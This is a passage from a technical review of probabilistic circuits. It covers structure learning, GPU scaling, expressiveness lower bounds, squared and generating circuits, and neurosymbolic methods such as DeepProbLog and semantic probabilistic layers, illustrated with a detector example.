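For circuits without determinism, Leland and Choi prove that a polynomial number of records is still enough. In their proof, they fill in the hidden choices in every possible way and run a tournament between the resulting circuits. They undercount these candidates, since three independent two-way choices have six weights but eight possible outcomes for each record. The conclusion still holds because a candidate depends only on how many records take each edge, so $M$ records allow at most $(M+1)^S$ candidates, which is few enough for the argument. The tournament would take exponential time, and the theorem gives no guarantee for EM.

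In practice nobody knows whether the graph can represent the true distribution, so Leland and Choi also give a bound on the total variation distance that doesn't assume it can and that can be computed from the data. They computed it for the training sets of 26 standard benchmarks. Because the distance can never exceed 1, the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which was true for only four of them. The lowest bound was 0.17, from 180,092 records, which still allows the probability of an event to be wrong by up to 17 percentage points.

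### Choosing the graph

LearnSPN, which Gens and Domingos introduced in 2013, builds a circuit from a table with one row per record and one column per variable. It first tests whether the columns fall into independent groups. If they do, it creates a product node and continues with each group separately. If not, it clusters similar rows and creates a sum node, whose weights are the clusters' shares of the rows. It stops when only one column is left.

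The independence tests can miss the dependence between the detectors. Suppose the log records what each detector did during each hazard, but not the state of the power. In 1,000 hazards, both detectors would miss about 3.5 times on average, compared with 2.6 if they were independent. No test can reliably detect that difference. A standard chi-squared test at the 5% level needs about 11,000 hazards to have an even chance of detecting the link. With fewer, LearnSPN would probably create a product node, a decision it never revisits, and the circuit would give the answer that was 26% too low.

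Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, call a Bayesian score perhaps the most principled alternative. It rates a graph $G$ by the probability of the data $D$, averaged over all possible weights:

$$P(D \mid G) = \int P(D \mid \theta, G)\, P(\theta \mid G)\, d\theta.$$

A Bayesian structure score averages the likelihood of the data over a graph's possible weights, weighted by their prior, so a graph with many weights doesn't score well just because a few settings fit the data. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this integral can be computed exactly for deterministic circuits, but a program still has to search through the possible graphs.

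Hidden Chow–Liu trees avoid most of the search. The algorithm measures how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other and finds the tree that links all the variables with the greatest total dependence. It then replaces each variable $X_j$ with a hidden variable $Z_j$ that has $h$ states, and attaches $X_j$ to it:

$$p(x) = \sum_{z} p(z_r) \prod_{j \ne r} p(z_j \mid z_{\text{parent}(j)}) \prod_j p(x_j \mid z_j),$$

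where $r$ is the root of the tree. If the tree is a chain, this is a hidden Markov model, with weights that can differ from step to step.

Another approach repeatedly splits the variables at random and relies on many weights to make up for the arbitrary graph. Sidheekh and Natarajan report that a big enough ensemble of random graphs can perform about as well as a learned graph. Random graphs can also have a regular layout, which suits GPUs.

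The newest approach trains a neural network to propose circuit graphs. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) uses a Transformer that generates a circuit symbol by symbol, with a grammar that blocks any step that would break smoothness or decomposability. The network is first trained to imitate LearnSPN, then trained by reinforcement learning with the fitted circuit's log-likelihood as the reward. On a benchmark with 16 binary variables, it closed 93% of the gap to LearnSPN but did not match that 2013 algorithm. Results on 69 variables are preliminary.

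Ju shows that the ideal version of this training would propose each graph with probability proportional to its posterior probability. But the experiment's settings raise the likelihood to the power 0.006 rather than the 1 that Bayes' rule requires, so disagreement among the proposed graphs is a poor measure of uncertainty about the structure. Early in training, EM updates to the input distributions lowered the log-likelihood from −5.37 to −25.30, so Ju used Adam for those distributions instead.

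### Large circuits on GPUs

GPUs are fastest at large, regular operations, so modern implementations group similar circuit nodes into layers instead of evaluating them one by one. In a hidden Chow–Liu tree, for example, the $h$ sum nodes for one hidden variable all combine the same $h$ inputs with different weights. Evaluating them together is a multiplication by an $h \times h$ matrix, and for a batch of records, it is a product of two matrices. Einsum Networks brought this approach to circuits in 2020. PyJuice, a 2024 software library, has scaled circuits to billions of weights, and Liu and colleagues say it is 100 times as fast as Google's earlier software.

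The largest circuit that Shao and Liu trained has 2,048 states per hidden variable and describes 768 colour values. Its dimensions imply about 3.2 billion weights, which take up 13 GB at four bytes each. The expected counts for EM need about as much memory again. Shao and Liu used servers with eight GPUs.

Doubling $h$ quadruples the size of each matrix. Monarch matrices, which Zhang and colleagues applied to circuits in 2025, use fewer weights by splitting each change of state into two smaller steps. With 1,024 states, we can label each state by a pair of numbers from 1 to 32. The first step changes the second number, with probabilities that depend on both current numbers. The next step changes the first number in the same way. Each step needs 32 matrices of size 32 × 32, so the two steps together have 65,536 weights, compared with 1,048,576 for a full matrix. Not every full matrix can be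 split this way.

### Likelihoods beside neural models

ImageNet32 is a standard collection of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Its usual measure is bits per dimension, the average number of bits that a model needs to encode each of an image's 3,072 colour values. Lower is better, and a model that knew nothing would need 8. Shao and Liu compare their circuits with ones of the same width that Gala and colleagues published in 2024:

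| Circuit, with 512 states or units | Year | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quad-tree layout | 2024 | 5.29 |
| Fixed quad-graph layout | 2024 | 5.26 |
| Quad-graph layout, derived from continuous hidden variables | 2024 | 5.09 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree with Anemone | 2026 | 4.65 |
| The same, with a better choice of tree and starting weights | 2026 | 4.64 |

The two groups differ in graph, training method, training time and colour encoding, so the table does not show which change helped most. The newer circuits also divide each image into four patches and treat these as independent, which must reduce their accuracy somewhat.

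Neural models perform much better. Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive network from 2016, reached 3.83 bits per dimension on an older version of the shrunken photographs. Results on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the gap of 0.8 bits per dimension amounts to about 2,500 bits per image.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained HMMs and two-layer Transformers on the Penn Treebank and part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. Each model summarised the preceding text as 8 to 128 numbers, and the Transformers predicted the next token better. One reason is that an HMM's prediction is a mixture of one distribution per state. A mixture cannot give a token a higher probability than the highest one among its components, and at most 128 components have to cover a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

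To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues gave the HMM a Transformer's output layer, which turns arbitrary scores into probabilities. The modified HMM roughly matched the Transformer on the Penn Treebank but still trailed it on WikiText-103. They also forced a Transformer to output mixtures, which made its predictions worse. The output layer therefore explains much of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the HMM's fixed way of combining information from the context. But the modified HMM is no longer a circuit, and it loses the fast exact marginals that were the reason for using one. The models are also tiny, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between HMMs and modern language models.

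### Why more weights help less and less

Shao and Liu trained the same hidden tree with different numbers of states, on 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet32:

| States per hidden variable | Log-likelihood per patch (nats) | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2,753.3 | – |
| 32 | −2,656.3 | 97.0 |
| 64 | −2,589.6 | 66.6 |
| 128 | −2,542.2 | 47.4 |
| 256 | −2,506.2 | 36.0 |
| 512 | −2,480.2 | 26.0 |
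| 1,024 | −2,467.5 | 12.7 |

The tree structure is part of the explanation. Each hidden variable separates the patch's colour values into two groups, and all the information one group contains about the other has to pass through that variable. A variable with $h$ states can carry at most $\log_2 h$ bits, so doubling $h$ raises the limit by only one bit.

The trained circuits carry far less information than their number of states allows. As the number of states grew from 16 to 2,048, the information carried rose by an average of only 0.23 bits per doubling. At 2,048 states, it averaged 3.62 bits out of a possible 11, while a neural estimator found an average of at least 8.37 bits in the data. The circuits therefore have the capacity to capture more of the dependence in the images, but training does not put the extra states to good use.

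Latent variable distillation, introduced in 2023, tries to make the hidden states useful from the start of training. A neural network first learns representations of the images, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into $h$ groups. The group labels serve as the values of the hidden variables, so the initial weights can be estimated by counting. EM then refines these weights. The method helped circuits that had stopped improving under older training methods.

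Distillation helps much less with Anemone. Compared with equal starting weights, it made Shao and Liu's circuits slightly worse with up to 64 states and improved them by at most 2.6 nats with more. Random noise did better than distillation at five of the seven sizes. The best approach was to train nine starts for two passes through the data, exclude those that crowded the images into too few states, and keep the one that assigned images to states most decisively. This gained 4.3 to 8.1 nats over equal weights. Much of distillation's earlier benefit seems to have come from breaking the symmetry between states, which other methods can do with less computation.

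Another response is to let the mixture weights depend on the input. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations*, divide the input space into regions and assign a different part of the circuit to each. Slanted boundaries between regions depend on several variables at once, which makes exact marginals intractable. If the regions follow the circuit's division of the variables, inference stays exact. Otherwise, their method replaces each region with a smaller and a larger box to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds, which ordinary variational training does not provide.

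## What tractability costs in expressiveness

Learned circuits fit images and text less well than neural models do. One possible reason is that decomposability limits what a circuit of a given size can represent. With enough nodes, a smooth and decomposable circuit can represent any distribution over finitely many values, because it can sum one product node for each possible world. Seven product nodes are enough for the two-detector example, which has seven possible worlds, but a distribution over 300 binary variables could need $2^{300}$.

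Computing a marginal takes time proportional to the circuit's size, so inference is impractical when the circuit is exponentially large. Theorists therefore study *expressive efficiency*, or how fast the smallest circuit for a distribution grows with the number of variables, and count polynomial growth as efficient. A *separation* is a proof that some distribution has polynomial-size circuits in one family but only exponentially large ones in another.

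### The copying example

Suppose $k$ detectors each send one random bit to a control room, and a backup log then repeats the $k$ bits in the same order. For $k = 2$, the joint probabilities of the original bits (rows) and the copy (columns) are:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **01** | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

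How many hidden states does an HMM need to produce this table? Let $z$ be its state just before the copy begins. Given $z$, the original bits $a$ and the copy $b$ are independent, so with $h$ states

$$p(a, b) = \sum_{z=1}^{h} p(a, z)\, p(b \mid z).$$

Each term is a column of numbers times a row, which is a table of rank 1. A sum of $h$ such tables has rank at most $h$. But the copying table has $2^k$ linearly independent rows, so its rank is $2^k$ and the HMM needs at least $2^k$ states, or 1,048,576 for 20 detectors.

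A circuit that pairs each bit with its copy is tiny:

$$p(a, b) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \Big(\tfrac12 [a_i{=}0][b_i{=}0] + \tfrac12 [a_i{=}1][b_i{=}1]\Big).$$

It has seven nodes per pair and one product node at the top, which makes 141 nodes for 20 detectors.

The HMM still needs many states when some error is allowed. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, consider models that give faulty copies up to a quarter of the total probability but keep the correct ones about equally likely. They prove a lower bound for shallow circuits by bounding the rank of this table, so the same bound applies to the number of states in an HMM. With 20 detectors, the HMM needs more than 87,000 states.

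### The choice of split

The HMM and the small circuit are both decomposable, but they split the variables differently. The HMM separates earlier bits from later ones, so all 20 bits of information have to pass through one hidden state. If each bit's copy came straight after it, an HMM would need to carry only one bit at a time.

The rank argument applies to every structured-decomposable circuit. For any group of variables in the circuit's hierarchy, the joint probabilities can be arranged in a table whose rows are the group's assignments and whose columns are the assignments of all the other variables. The rank of this table is at most the number of nodes whose scope is that group.

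Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on artificial sequences in which every token appears twice. They trained circuits that differed only in the order of their inputs, and a Transformer for comparison. The table gives the average loss per token in nats, where lower is better:

| Position of the copy | Circuit pairing neighbours | Circuit pairing distant tokens | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 3.16 | 6.28 | 3.02 |
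| Half a sequence later | 6.30 | 3.14 | 3.02 |

With the right order, the circuit comes close to the Transformer. With the wrong one, its loss doubles.

Sometimes no single variable order works. Suppose the backup log starts at a random detector and wraps around, and an extra variable records the starting point. For each starting point, the pairing circuit above works with the pairs shifted. The sum of the $k$ shifted circuits has about $7k^2$ nodes. It is decomposable but not structured-decomposable, because each starting point pairs the bits differently.

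A structured-decomposable circuit must use the same hierarchy for all starting points. Some group in that hierarchy contains between a third and two thirds of the $2k$ bits. Averaged over the starting points, at least 4/9 of the pairs have one bit inside the group and one outside. For at least one starting point, the rank is therefore at least $2^{4k/9}$, and the circuit needs at least that many nodes. For 90 detectors, this lower bound is about a trillion nodes, while the circuit without a shared hierarchy has about 57,000. But an engineer who chooses the smaller circuit can't rely on multiplying it efficiently by another circuit, such as one that encodes a constraint.

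### Lower bounds for every split

A decomposable circuit can split the variables differently in different branches, so the rank of one table does not limit its size. Martens and Medabalimi use a weaker fact. If the circuit has size $s$ and no negative weights, its output is a sum of at most $s^2$ terms,

$$\sum_i g_i(y_i)\, h_i(z_i),$$

where $y_i$ and $z_i$ are separate groups that together contain all the variables, and each has between a third and two thirds of them. If each such term can cover only a tiny part of a distribution, the circuit must be large.

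For logical circuits, each term corresponds to a *rectangle*, the set of assignments formed by combining every partial assignment in one set with every one in another. A rectangle that separates a bit from its copy cannot keep the two equal unless it fixes their value, because if it contains both 00 and 11, it also contains 01 and 10. Researchers in communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of the input, had already found functions that need exponentially many rectangles. In *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (2016), Bova, Capelli, Mengel and Slivovsky used these functions to prove that some CNF formulas need exponentially large decomposable circuits, and that also requiring determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger.

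These bounds do not depend on any unproven assumption. Nor does the main theorem of Martens and Medabalimi, which concerns a distribution whose marginals are easy to compute by other means. Suppose $m$ detectors need cables that connect them all without forming a loop. Such a layout is a spanning tree, and there are $m^{m-2}$ of them. Choose one uniformly at random, with a binary variable for each possible cable. A determinant counts the spanning trees that contain certain cables and avoid others, so every marginal takes polynomial time. Yet every smooth and decomposable circuit with non-negative weights for this distribution has a size exponential in $m$. The proof has four steps:

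1. **Write the circuit as a sum of terms $g_i h_i$.** No term is negative, so nothing can cancel, and every term must be zero on every layout that is not a spanning tree.
2. **Colour the cables.** For one term, colour a cable red if $g$ depends on it and blue if $h$ does. At least $m^3/60$ triangles of cables then contain both colours.
3. **Find the forbidden combinations.** Take a triangle with two red cables and one blue. If $g$ were positive for some layout with both red cables, and $h$ for some layout with the blue one, their product would be positive for a layout containing the whole triangle, which is a loop. So either $g$ is zero whenever both red cables are present, or $h$ is zero whenever the blue one is.
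4. **Count the trees that remain.** A random spanning tree almost always breaks at least one of these many restrictions. Each term therefore covers at most a fraction $2^{-m/15120}$ of the trees, and covering them all takes at least $2^{m/15120}$ terms.

Since $s^2$ is at least this large, $s$ is at least $2^{m/30240}$. Martens and Medabalimi did not try to optimise the constant, and the bound is very weak. With 30,240 detectors and 457 million possible cables, it guarantees only that the circuit has at least two nodes.

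A circuit's size also depends on the shape of its graph. LearnSPN produces trees, in which no two nodes share an input. Martens and Medabalimi show that some functions of $n$ variables have circuits of size about $n^{4/3}$ but need trees of size $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$, which grows faster than any polynomial. *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) shows that some functions have trees of size about $n \log n$ at depth $2 \log_2 n$ but need trees of super-polynomial size if the depth grows more slowly than $\log n$.

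Accepting an approximate distribution does not always remove these limits on expressiveness. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proves that approximating a distribution with any model that has tractable marginals is NP-hard in general, even if the approximation only has to keep a standard measure of divergence below a fixed bound. It also shows that a deterministic circuit can need exponential size even to approximate a distribution that has a small decomposable circuit.

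### Subtraction and squaring

The spanning tree proof depends on non-negative terms being unable to cancel. Negative weights allow cancellation, which can save many nodes. *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring* (Loconte, Sladek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points scattered in a ring. A mixture that only adds bell curves needs many of them around the ring, but subtracting a narrow bell curve from a wide one produces a ring with only two.

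The difficulty is that subtraction can produce negative probabilities. Loconte and colleagues avoid this by squaring the output. For a mixture of functions $c_i$ with weights $w_i$ of either sign, the model is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_i w_i c_i(x)\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, c_i(x)\, c_j(x),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For example, $(D_1 - D_2)^2$ is 1 when exactly one of the two detectors catches a hazard and 0 otherwise.

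A deep circuit $c$ can be squared efficiently if it is structured-decomposable. Marginals, conditionals and sampling remain tractable, but the squared circuit can have about $|c|^2$ edges. Training takes less compute than this size suggests, because the program needs the squared circuit only to compute $Z$, once per batch, and can evaluate each record on $c$.

Computing the extra terms can still be too slow. *3D Student Splatting and Scooping* (2025), which represents three-dimensional scenes as mixtures, keeps the negative weights but drops the squaring, which made the model much slower because every pair of components interacts.

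With subtraction, the nodes inside the circuit no longer represent probabilities, so expectation-maximisation does not apply in its usual form. Subtraction also adds no expressiveness if the circuit must support the fast method for finding most probable explanations. That method requires determinism, which makes all the cross terms $c_i c_j$ in the square vanish and leaves only the non-negative weights $w_i^2$.

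### Separations in both directions

To prove that subtraction can help exponentially, Loconte and colleagues use a function that we can read as a rule about faulty detectors. Let $X_u$ be 1 if detector $u$ is faulty, and let $E$ be the set of neighbouring pairs. The function is

$$\Big(1 - \sum_{uv \in E} X_u X_v\Big)^2.$$

It is zero when exactly one neighbouring pair is faulty, and positive otherwise. For three detectors in a row, the five assignments with no faulty pair have weight 1, the two with one faulty pair have weight 0, and the one with two has weight 1, so $Z = 6$. The squared circuit gets the same total without listing assignments. Since $X^2 = X$ for binary variables, the function expands to

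$$1 - X_1X_2 - X_2X_3 + 2X_1X_2X_3,$$

and summing each term over all eight assignments gives $8 - 2 - 2 + 2 = 6$.

For $n$ detectors, the squared circuit has about $n^2$ edges. If the detectors are in a row, a circuit without subtraction could also be small, because it only has to track the number of faulty pairs. But Loconte and colleagues prove that for well-connected layouts, every structured-decomposable circuit with non-negative weights has size exponential in $n$.

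Squaring can also make things exponentially worse. Wang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, consider a distribution in which the weight of a string of bits is the binary number it encodes, plus one. Two bits $a$ and $b$ have weight $1 + 2a + b$:

| | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 1 | 2 |
| $a = 1$ | 3 | 4 |

An ordinary circuit adds these terms, so its size is linear in the number of bits, $n$. A squared circuit must start from a structured-decomposable circuit for the square root, whose table contains $\pm 1$, $\pm\sqrt2$, $\pm\sqrt3$ and $\pm 2$. The original table has rank at most 2 for every division of the bits between rows and columns. But the table of square roots includes the roots of many different primes, and Wang and Van den Broeck use these to prove that its rank is exponential in $n$ for every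 balanced division and every choice of signs.

Loconte, Mengel and Vergari (2024) independently proved a similar result in *Sum of Squares Circuits*. Neither family is therefore better in general, so a researcher choosing between them would need to know something about the distribution.

### Sums of squares

Both groups solve this problem by adding up several squares. The binary number is then easy again, because $a^2 = a$ and $b^2 = b$:

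$$1 + 2a + b = 1^2 + (\sqrt2\, a)^2 + b^2.$$

Wang and Van den Broeck's *Inception circuits* have two kinds of hidden variable, $u$ outside the square and $w$ inside it:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_u \Big|\sum_w f(x, u, w)\Big|^2.$$

This reduces to an ordinary structured-decomposable circuit with non-negative weights if $w$ is removed, and to a squared circuit if $u$ is removed. The weights can be complex, which amounts to adding two real squares, since $|r + is|^2 = r^2 + s^2$. Marginals and conditionals stay tractable, and the extra computation is again at most quadratic.

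Loconte, Mengel and Vergari show that a sum of squares can be exponentially smaller than either an ordinary structured-decomposable circuit or a single squared one. Their proof uses a switch to choose between two functions: the rule about faulty detectors, which is hard to represent without subtraction, and a function like the binary number, which is hard to represent with a single square. A sum of squares can represent both in size at most about $n^3$. They also propose multiplying a sum of squares by an ordinary circuit, which can compactly represent exponentially many squares.

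These models have had mixed success in practice. Inception circuits outperformed both older kinds on shrunken ImageNet photographs, even with equal computation time. A single square did not help on images in preliminary tests by Loconte, Sladek and colleagues, although it usually helped on tables of continuous measurements.

*Negations are powerful even in small depth* (December 2025) constructs a polynomial that is the difference of two small circuits, each three layers deep and without negative weights. Any circuit that computes this polynomial without subtraction has exponential size, even if it is deep and not decomposable.

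### Generating circuits

Spanning trees have tractable marginals because of a determinant, and determinants use subtraction. Zhang, Juba and Van den Broeck proposed *probabilistic generating circuits* in 2021 to make use of this. Such a circuit does not compute the probability of an assignment directly. It computes a polynomial with one term for each assignment, whose coefficient is that assignment's probability. For three detectors and three possible cables $a$, $b$ and $c$, there are three spanning trees, each with two cables, and the polynomial is

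$$g = \tfrac13 (ab + ac + bc) = \tfrac13 \det \begin{pmatrix} a + c & -a \\ -a & a + b \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out the determinant gives $(a+c)(a+b) - a^2$, so the unwanted $a^2$ cancels. For $m$ detectors, the number of terms grows exponentially, but the determinant still has a circuit of polynomial size.

To find the probability that cable $a$ is present and $b$ is absent, regardless of $c$, we set $a = t$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$. This gives $t/3$, so the probability is the coefficient of $t$, 1/3. With more observed cables, we need the coefficient of a higher power of $t$. A program can find it by evaluating the circuit at up to $n + 1$ values of $t$, so marginals and conditionals take about $n$ times as long to compute as on an ordinary circuit.

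The uniform distribution over spanning trees belongs to a larger class called *determinantal point processes*, which favour varied selections. Suppose an inspector picks detectors to test and wants to avoid testing two neighbours together. With a matrix $K$ that has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere, the inspector tests each of two neighbours with probability 0.5, but tests both with probability only

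$$0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.09.$$

The generating polynomial is $\det(I - K + K\,\mathrm{diag}(z))$, which here equals $0.09 + 0.41 z_1 + 0.41 z_2 + 0.09 z_1 z_2$.

Replacing each input $[X{=}1]$ with $z$ and each $[X{=}0]$ with 1 converts any smooth and decomposable circuit over binary variables into a generating circuit without making it larger. The reverse conversion can make the circuit exponentially larger if the weights must be non-negative, as the spanning trees show. Agarwal and Bläser proved in 2024 that this advantage comes from the negative weights and not from the polynomial, and that the marginals of generating circuits are not tractable in general when variables can take more than two values.

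No known family of circuits covers every distribution with tractable marginals. Broadrick and colleagues construct simple functions that an algorithm can marginalise in polynomial time but that have no small circuit of any known tractable kind, unless counting problems in #P are easy. They also show that a small circuit must exist if the algorithm can handle *virtual evidence*, which gives weights to a variable's values instead of fixing one of them, using only a limited set of arithmetic operations. A tractable algorithm that doesn't meet these conditions could still be useful, but researchers would have to look for it outside the circuit framework.

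### Do the bounds matter in practice?

Peharz emphasises that circuits perform exact inference in one or a few passes, using essentially the same amount of computation as neural networks. This is true when the circuit and the network are the same size, but the lower bounds concern how large the circuit has to be.

Martens and Medabalimi ask whether natural distributions resemble their spanning-tree distribution. They also accept that distributions with intractable marginals may be impossible for any model to learn, in which case it hardly matters that circuits cannot represent them. Sidheekh and Natarajan, by contrast, describe a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability, and say that tractable models still struggle to capture dependencies as data become more complex.

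Zhao and colleagues argue that limited expressiveness explains much of the gap between circuits and language models. They blame the output layer, as described earlier, and the fixed hierarchy. Their evidence about the hierarchy is convincing for artificial data but much weaker for real text. They combined circuits with different hierarchies, and compared the loss with that of the best single circuit:

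| Data | Best single hierarchy | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial mixture of near and distant copies | 6.22 | 5.43 |
| Airline enquiries | 6.98 | 6.76 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.53 | 6.53 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on the Penn Treebank to the difficulty of training such combinations. Their circuits for this dataset also had only eight nodes for each group of variables, so they may have been too narrow to benefit from a better hierarchy. In another test, they forced a Transformer to pass information along a fixed tree. Its loss on the Penn Treebank increased only from 3.82 to 3.83 or 3.87, depending on the tree, so a fixed structure alone does not seem to raise the loss much there.

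For images, training seems to be the more urgent problem, because Shao and Liu's circuits left most of their capacity unused, which a lower bound cannot explain.

The copying example is quite realistic for text, however, because people repeat names, quotations and numbers, often a long way apart. An HMM that can repeat any ten-digit phone number needs at least ten billion states, one for each possible number. No matter how well it is trained, an HMM with 4,096 states can carry at most 12 bits from one part of a text to the next, but picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes up to 15.6 bits.

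## Neural networks that feed an exact reasoner

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which process images and text much better than circuits do, with circuits, which answer far more kinds of question exactly. The network turns a picture or a sentence into probabilities for a few simple facts, and an exact method computes what those probabilities imply.

### The neural predicate

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, let a neural network supply some of the probabilities in a ProbLog program. Their best-known example adds two handwritten digits:

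```
nn(m_digit, X, [0,...,9]) :: digit(X,0); ... ; digit(X,9).
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), Z is A+B.
```

The first line is a *neural predicate*. For an image `X`, the network `m_digit` outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1, and exactly one of the ten corresponding facts is true. The second line is an ordinary rule. ProbLog then grounds the program, compiles it into a circuit and evaluates the circuit as usual.

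The training data are pairs of images labelled only with their sum, so nobody tells the network what any single digit is. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, and the half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give 8 with non-zero probability, so

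$$P(\text{sum} = 8) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

Training tries to make $-\log P$ small. The derivative of $P$ with respect to the probability that the first image is a 3 is 0.7, the probability of the matching 5. For a 5 in the first image it is 0.2, and for an 8 it is 0. The circuit computes these derivatives in its backward pass, and ordinary backpropagation carries them on into the network. If $s_k$ is the raw score that the network gives digit $k$ before turning scores into probabilities $p_k$, the result is

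$$\frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial s_k} = p_k - P(\text{digit} = k \mid \text{sum} = 8).$$

Given the sum, the first digit is a 3 with probability 0.42/0.48 = 0.875 and a 5 with probability 0.125. The gradients are therefore −0.275 for 3, 0.175 for 5 and 0.1 for 8, so gradient descent raises the score of 3 and lowers the other two. Exact inference in effect gives the network a soft label, because the formula would be the same if someone had labelled the image as a 3, with 1 in place of 0.875.

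At the start of training, these labels provide very little information. If every digit has probability 0.1, a sum of 8 shows only that neither digit is a 9. But a sum of 0 or 18 determines both digits, and what the network learns from those pairs makes the other sums more informative.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an image classifier that had one output for each of the 19 possible sums of two digits. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, which the classifier couldn't do.

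The reasoning is exact, but it starts from the network's estimates. If a camera and a network replaced the fixed hazard rate in the two-detector example, the probability of a missed hazard would be $0.0034975\,p$, where $p$ is the network's probability that there is a hazard. If the network outputs 0.005 when the right value is 0.01, the computed probability of a missed hazard is half what it should be. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a hybrid system's output inherits the limits of every fitted component on the path that leads to it.

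### Penalising or excluding forbidden outputs

Sometimes an engineer wants a network's outputs to satisfy a rule without running a logic program. Suppose a network estimates from a photograph of the detectors' control panel that the power has failed ($F$) with probability 0.3 and that detector 1 is registering a hazard ($C$) with probability 0.6. The detector needs power, so $F$ and $C$ cannot both be true. If the network treats them as independent, it gives this impossible combination a probability of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$.

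Semantic loss, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, adds a penalty to the training objective. For a constraint $\alpha$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$, the penalty is

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \text{ satisfies } \alpha} \ \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i),$$

up to a constant factor. The sum is a weighted model count, here 0.82, so the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. It depends only on what the constraint means and not on how the engineer writes it, which is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic.

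The penalty needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled data. With 100 labelled digit images, Xu and colleagues raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4% by penalising it whenever its output for an unlabelled image did not pick exactly one digit. Much of this gain seems to come from pushing the network towards confident answers, since a simpler penalty on uncertainty reached 96.3%.

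A penalty discourages forbidden outputs but does not prevent them. *Semantic probabilistic layers*, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do prevent them. The layer replaces the network's last step with

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\; c(x, y')},$$

where $q$ is a probabilistic circuit whose weights the network sets, and $c$ is a circuit that equals 1 if $y$ satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. On the control panel, the impossible combination gets probability 0, and dividing the other three by 0.82 gives 0.146 for a power failure alone, 0.512 for a detection alone and 0.341 for neither. This is fast if the two circuits are compatible.

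Ahmed and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks: finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid, predicting how people rank types of sushi, and finding the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II.

| Task | Result | Plain network | Semantic loss | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
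| Sushi ranking | Valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft path | Valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| | Exactly right | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

Only the layer guarantees valid outputs. Some layers use the fast maximising pass to select an output even though their circuits are not deterministic. This approximation can miss the most probable path, but the guarantee still holds because any path it returns has non-zero probability and is therefore valid.

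However, the layer enforces its constraint even when the constraint is wrong. If detector 1 turns out to have a backup battery, the layer will still assign a probability of exactly zero to a detection during a power failure, whatever the photograph shows. Semantic loss imposes the constraint only as a penalty, which enough labelled examples can outweigh.

### How far exact methods scale

Training evaluates the same circuit thousands of times with different probabilities, so compiling the circuit can save time overall even when compilation is slow. Until recently the evaluations were slow too, because compiled circuits have irregular connections that GPUs handle poorly, and many systems evaluated them node by node on a CPU.

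*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the nodes into layers by their height in the circuit, and adds nodes that pass a value upwards so that every input comes from the layer directly below. For the missed hazard, the first layer computes $\neg F \times \neg W_1 \times \neg W_2 = 0.0024975$ and passes on $F$ and $H$. The second adds $F = 0.001$ to get 0.0034975 and passes on $H$, and the last multiplies by $H = 0.01$. Each layer is described by two lists of indices, one for which values to fetch and one for which to combine. Standard GPU libraries already include both operations, and the paper reports speedups of several orders of magnitude, although compiling the circuit is as hard as before.

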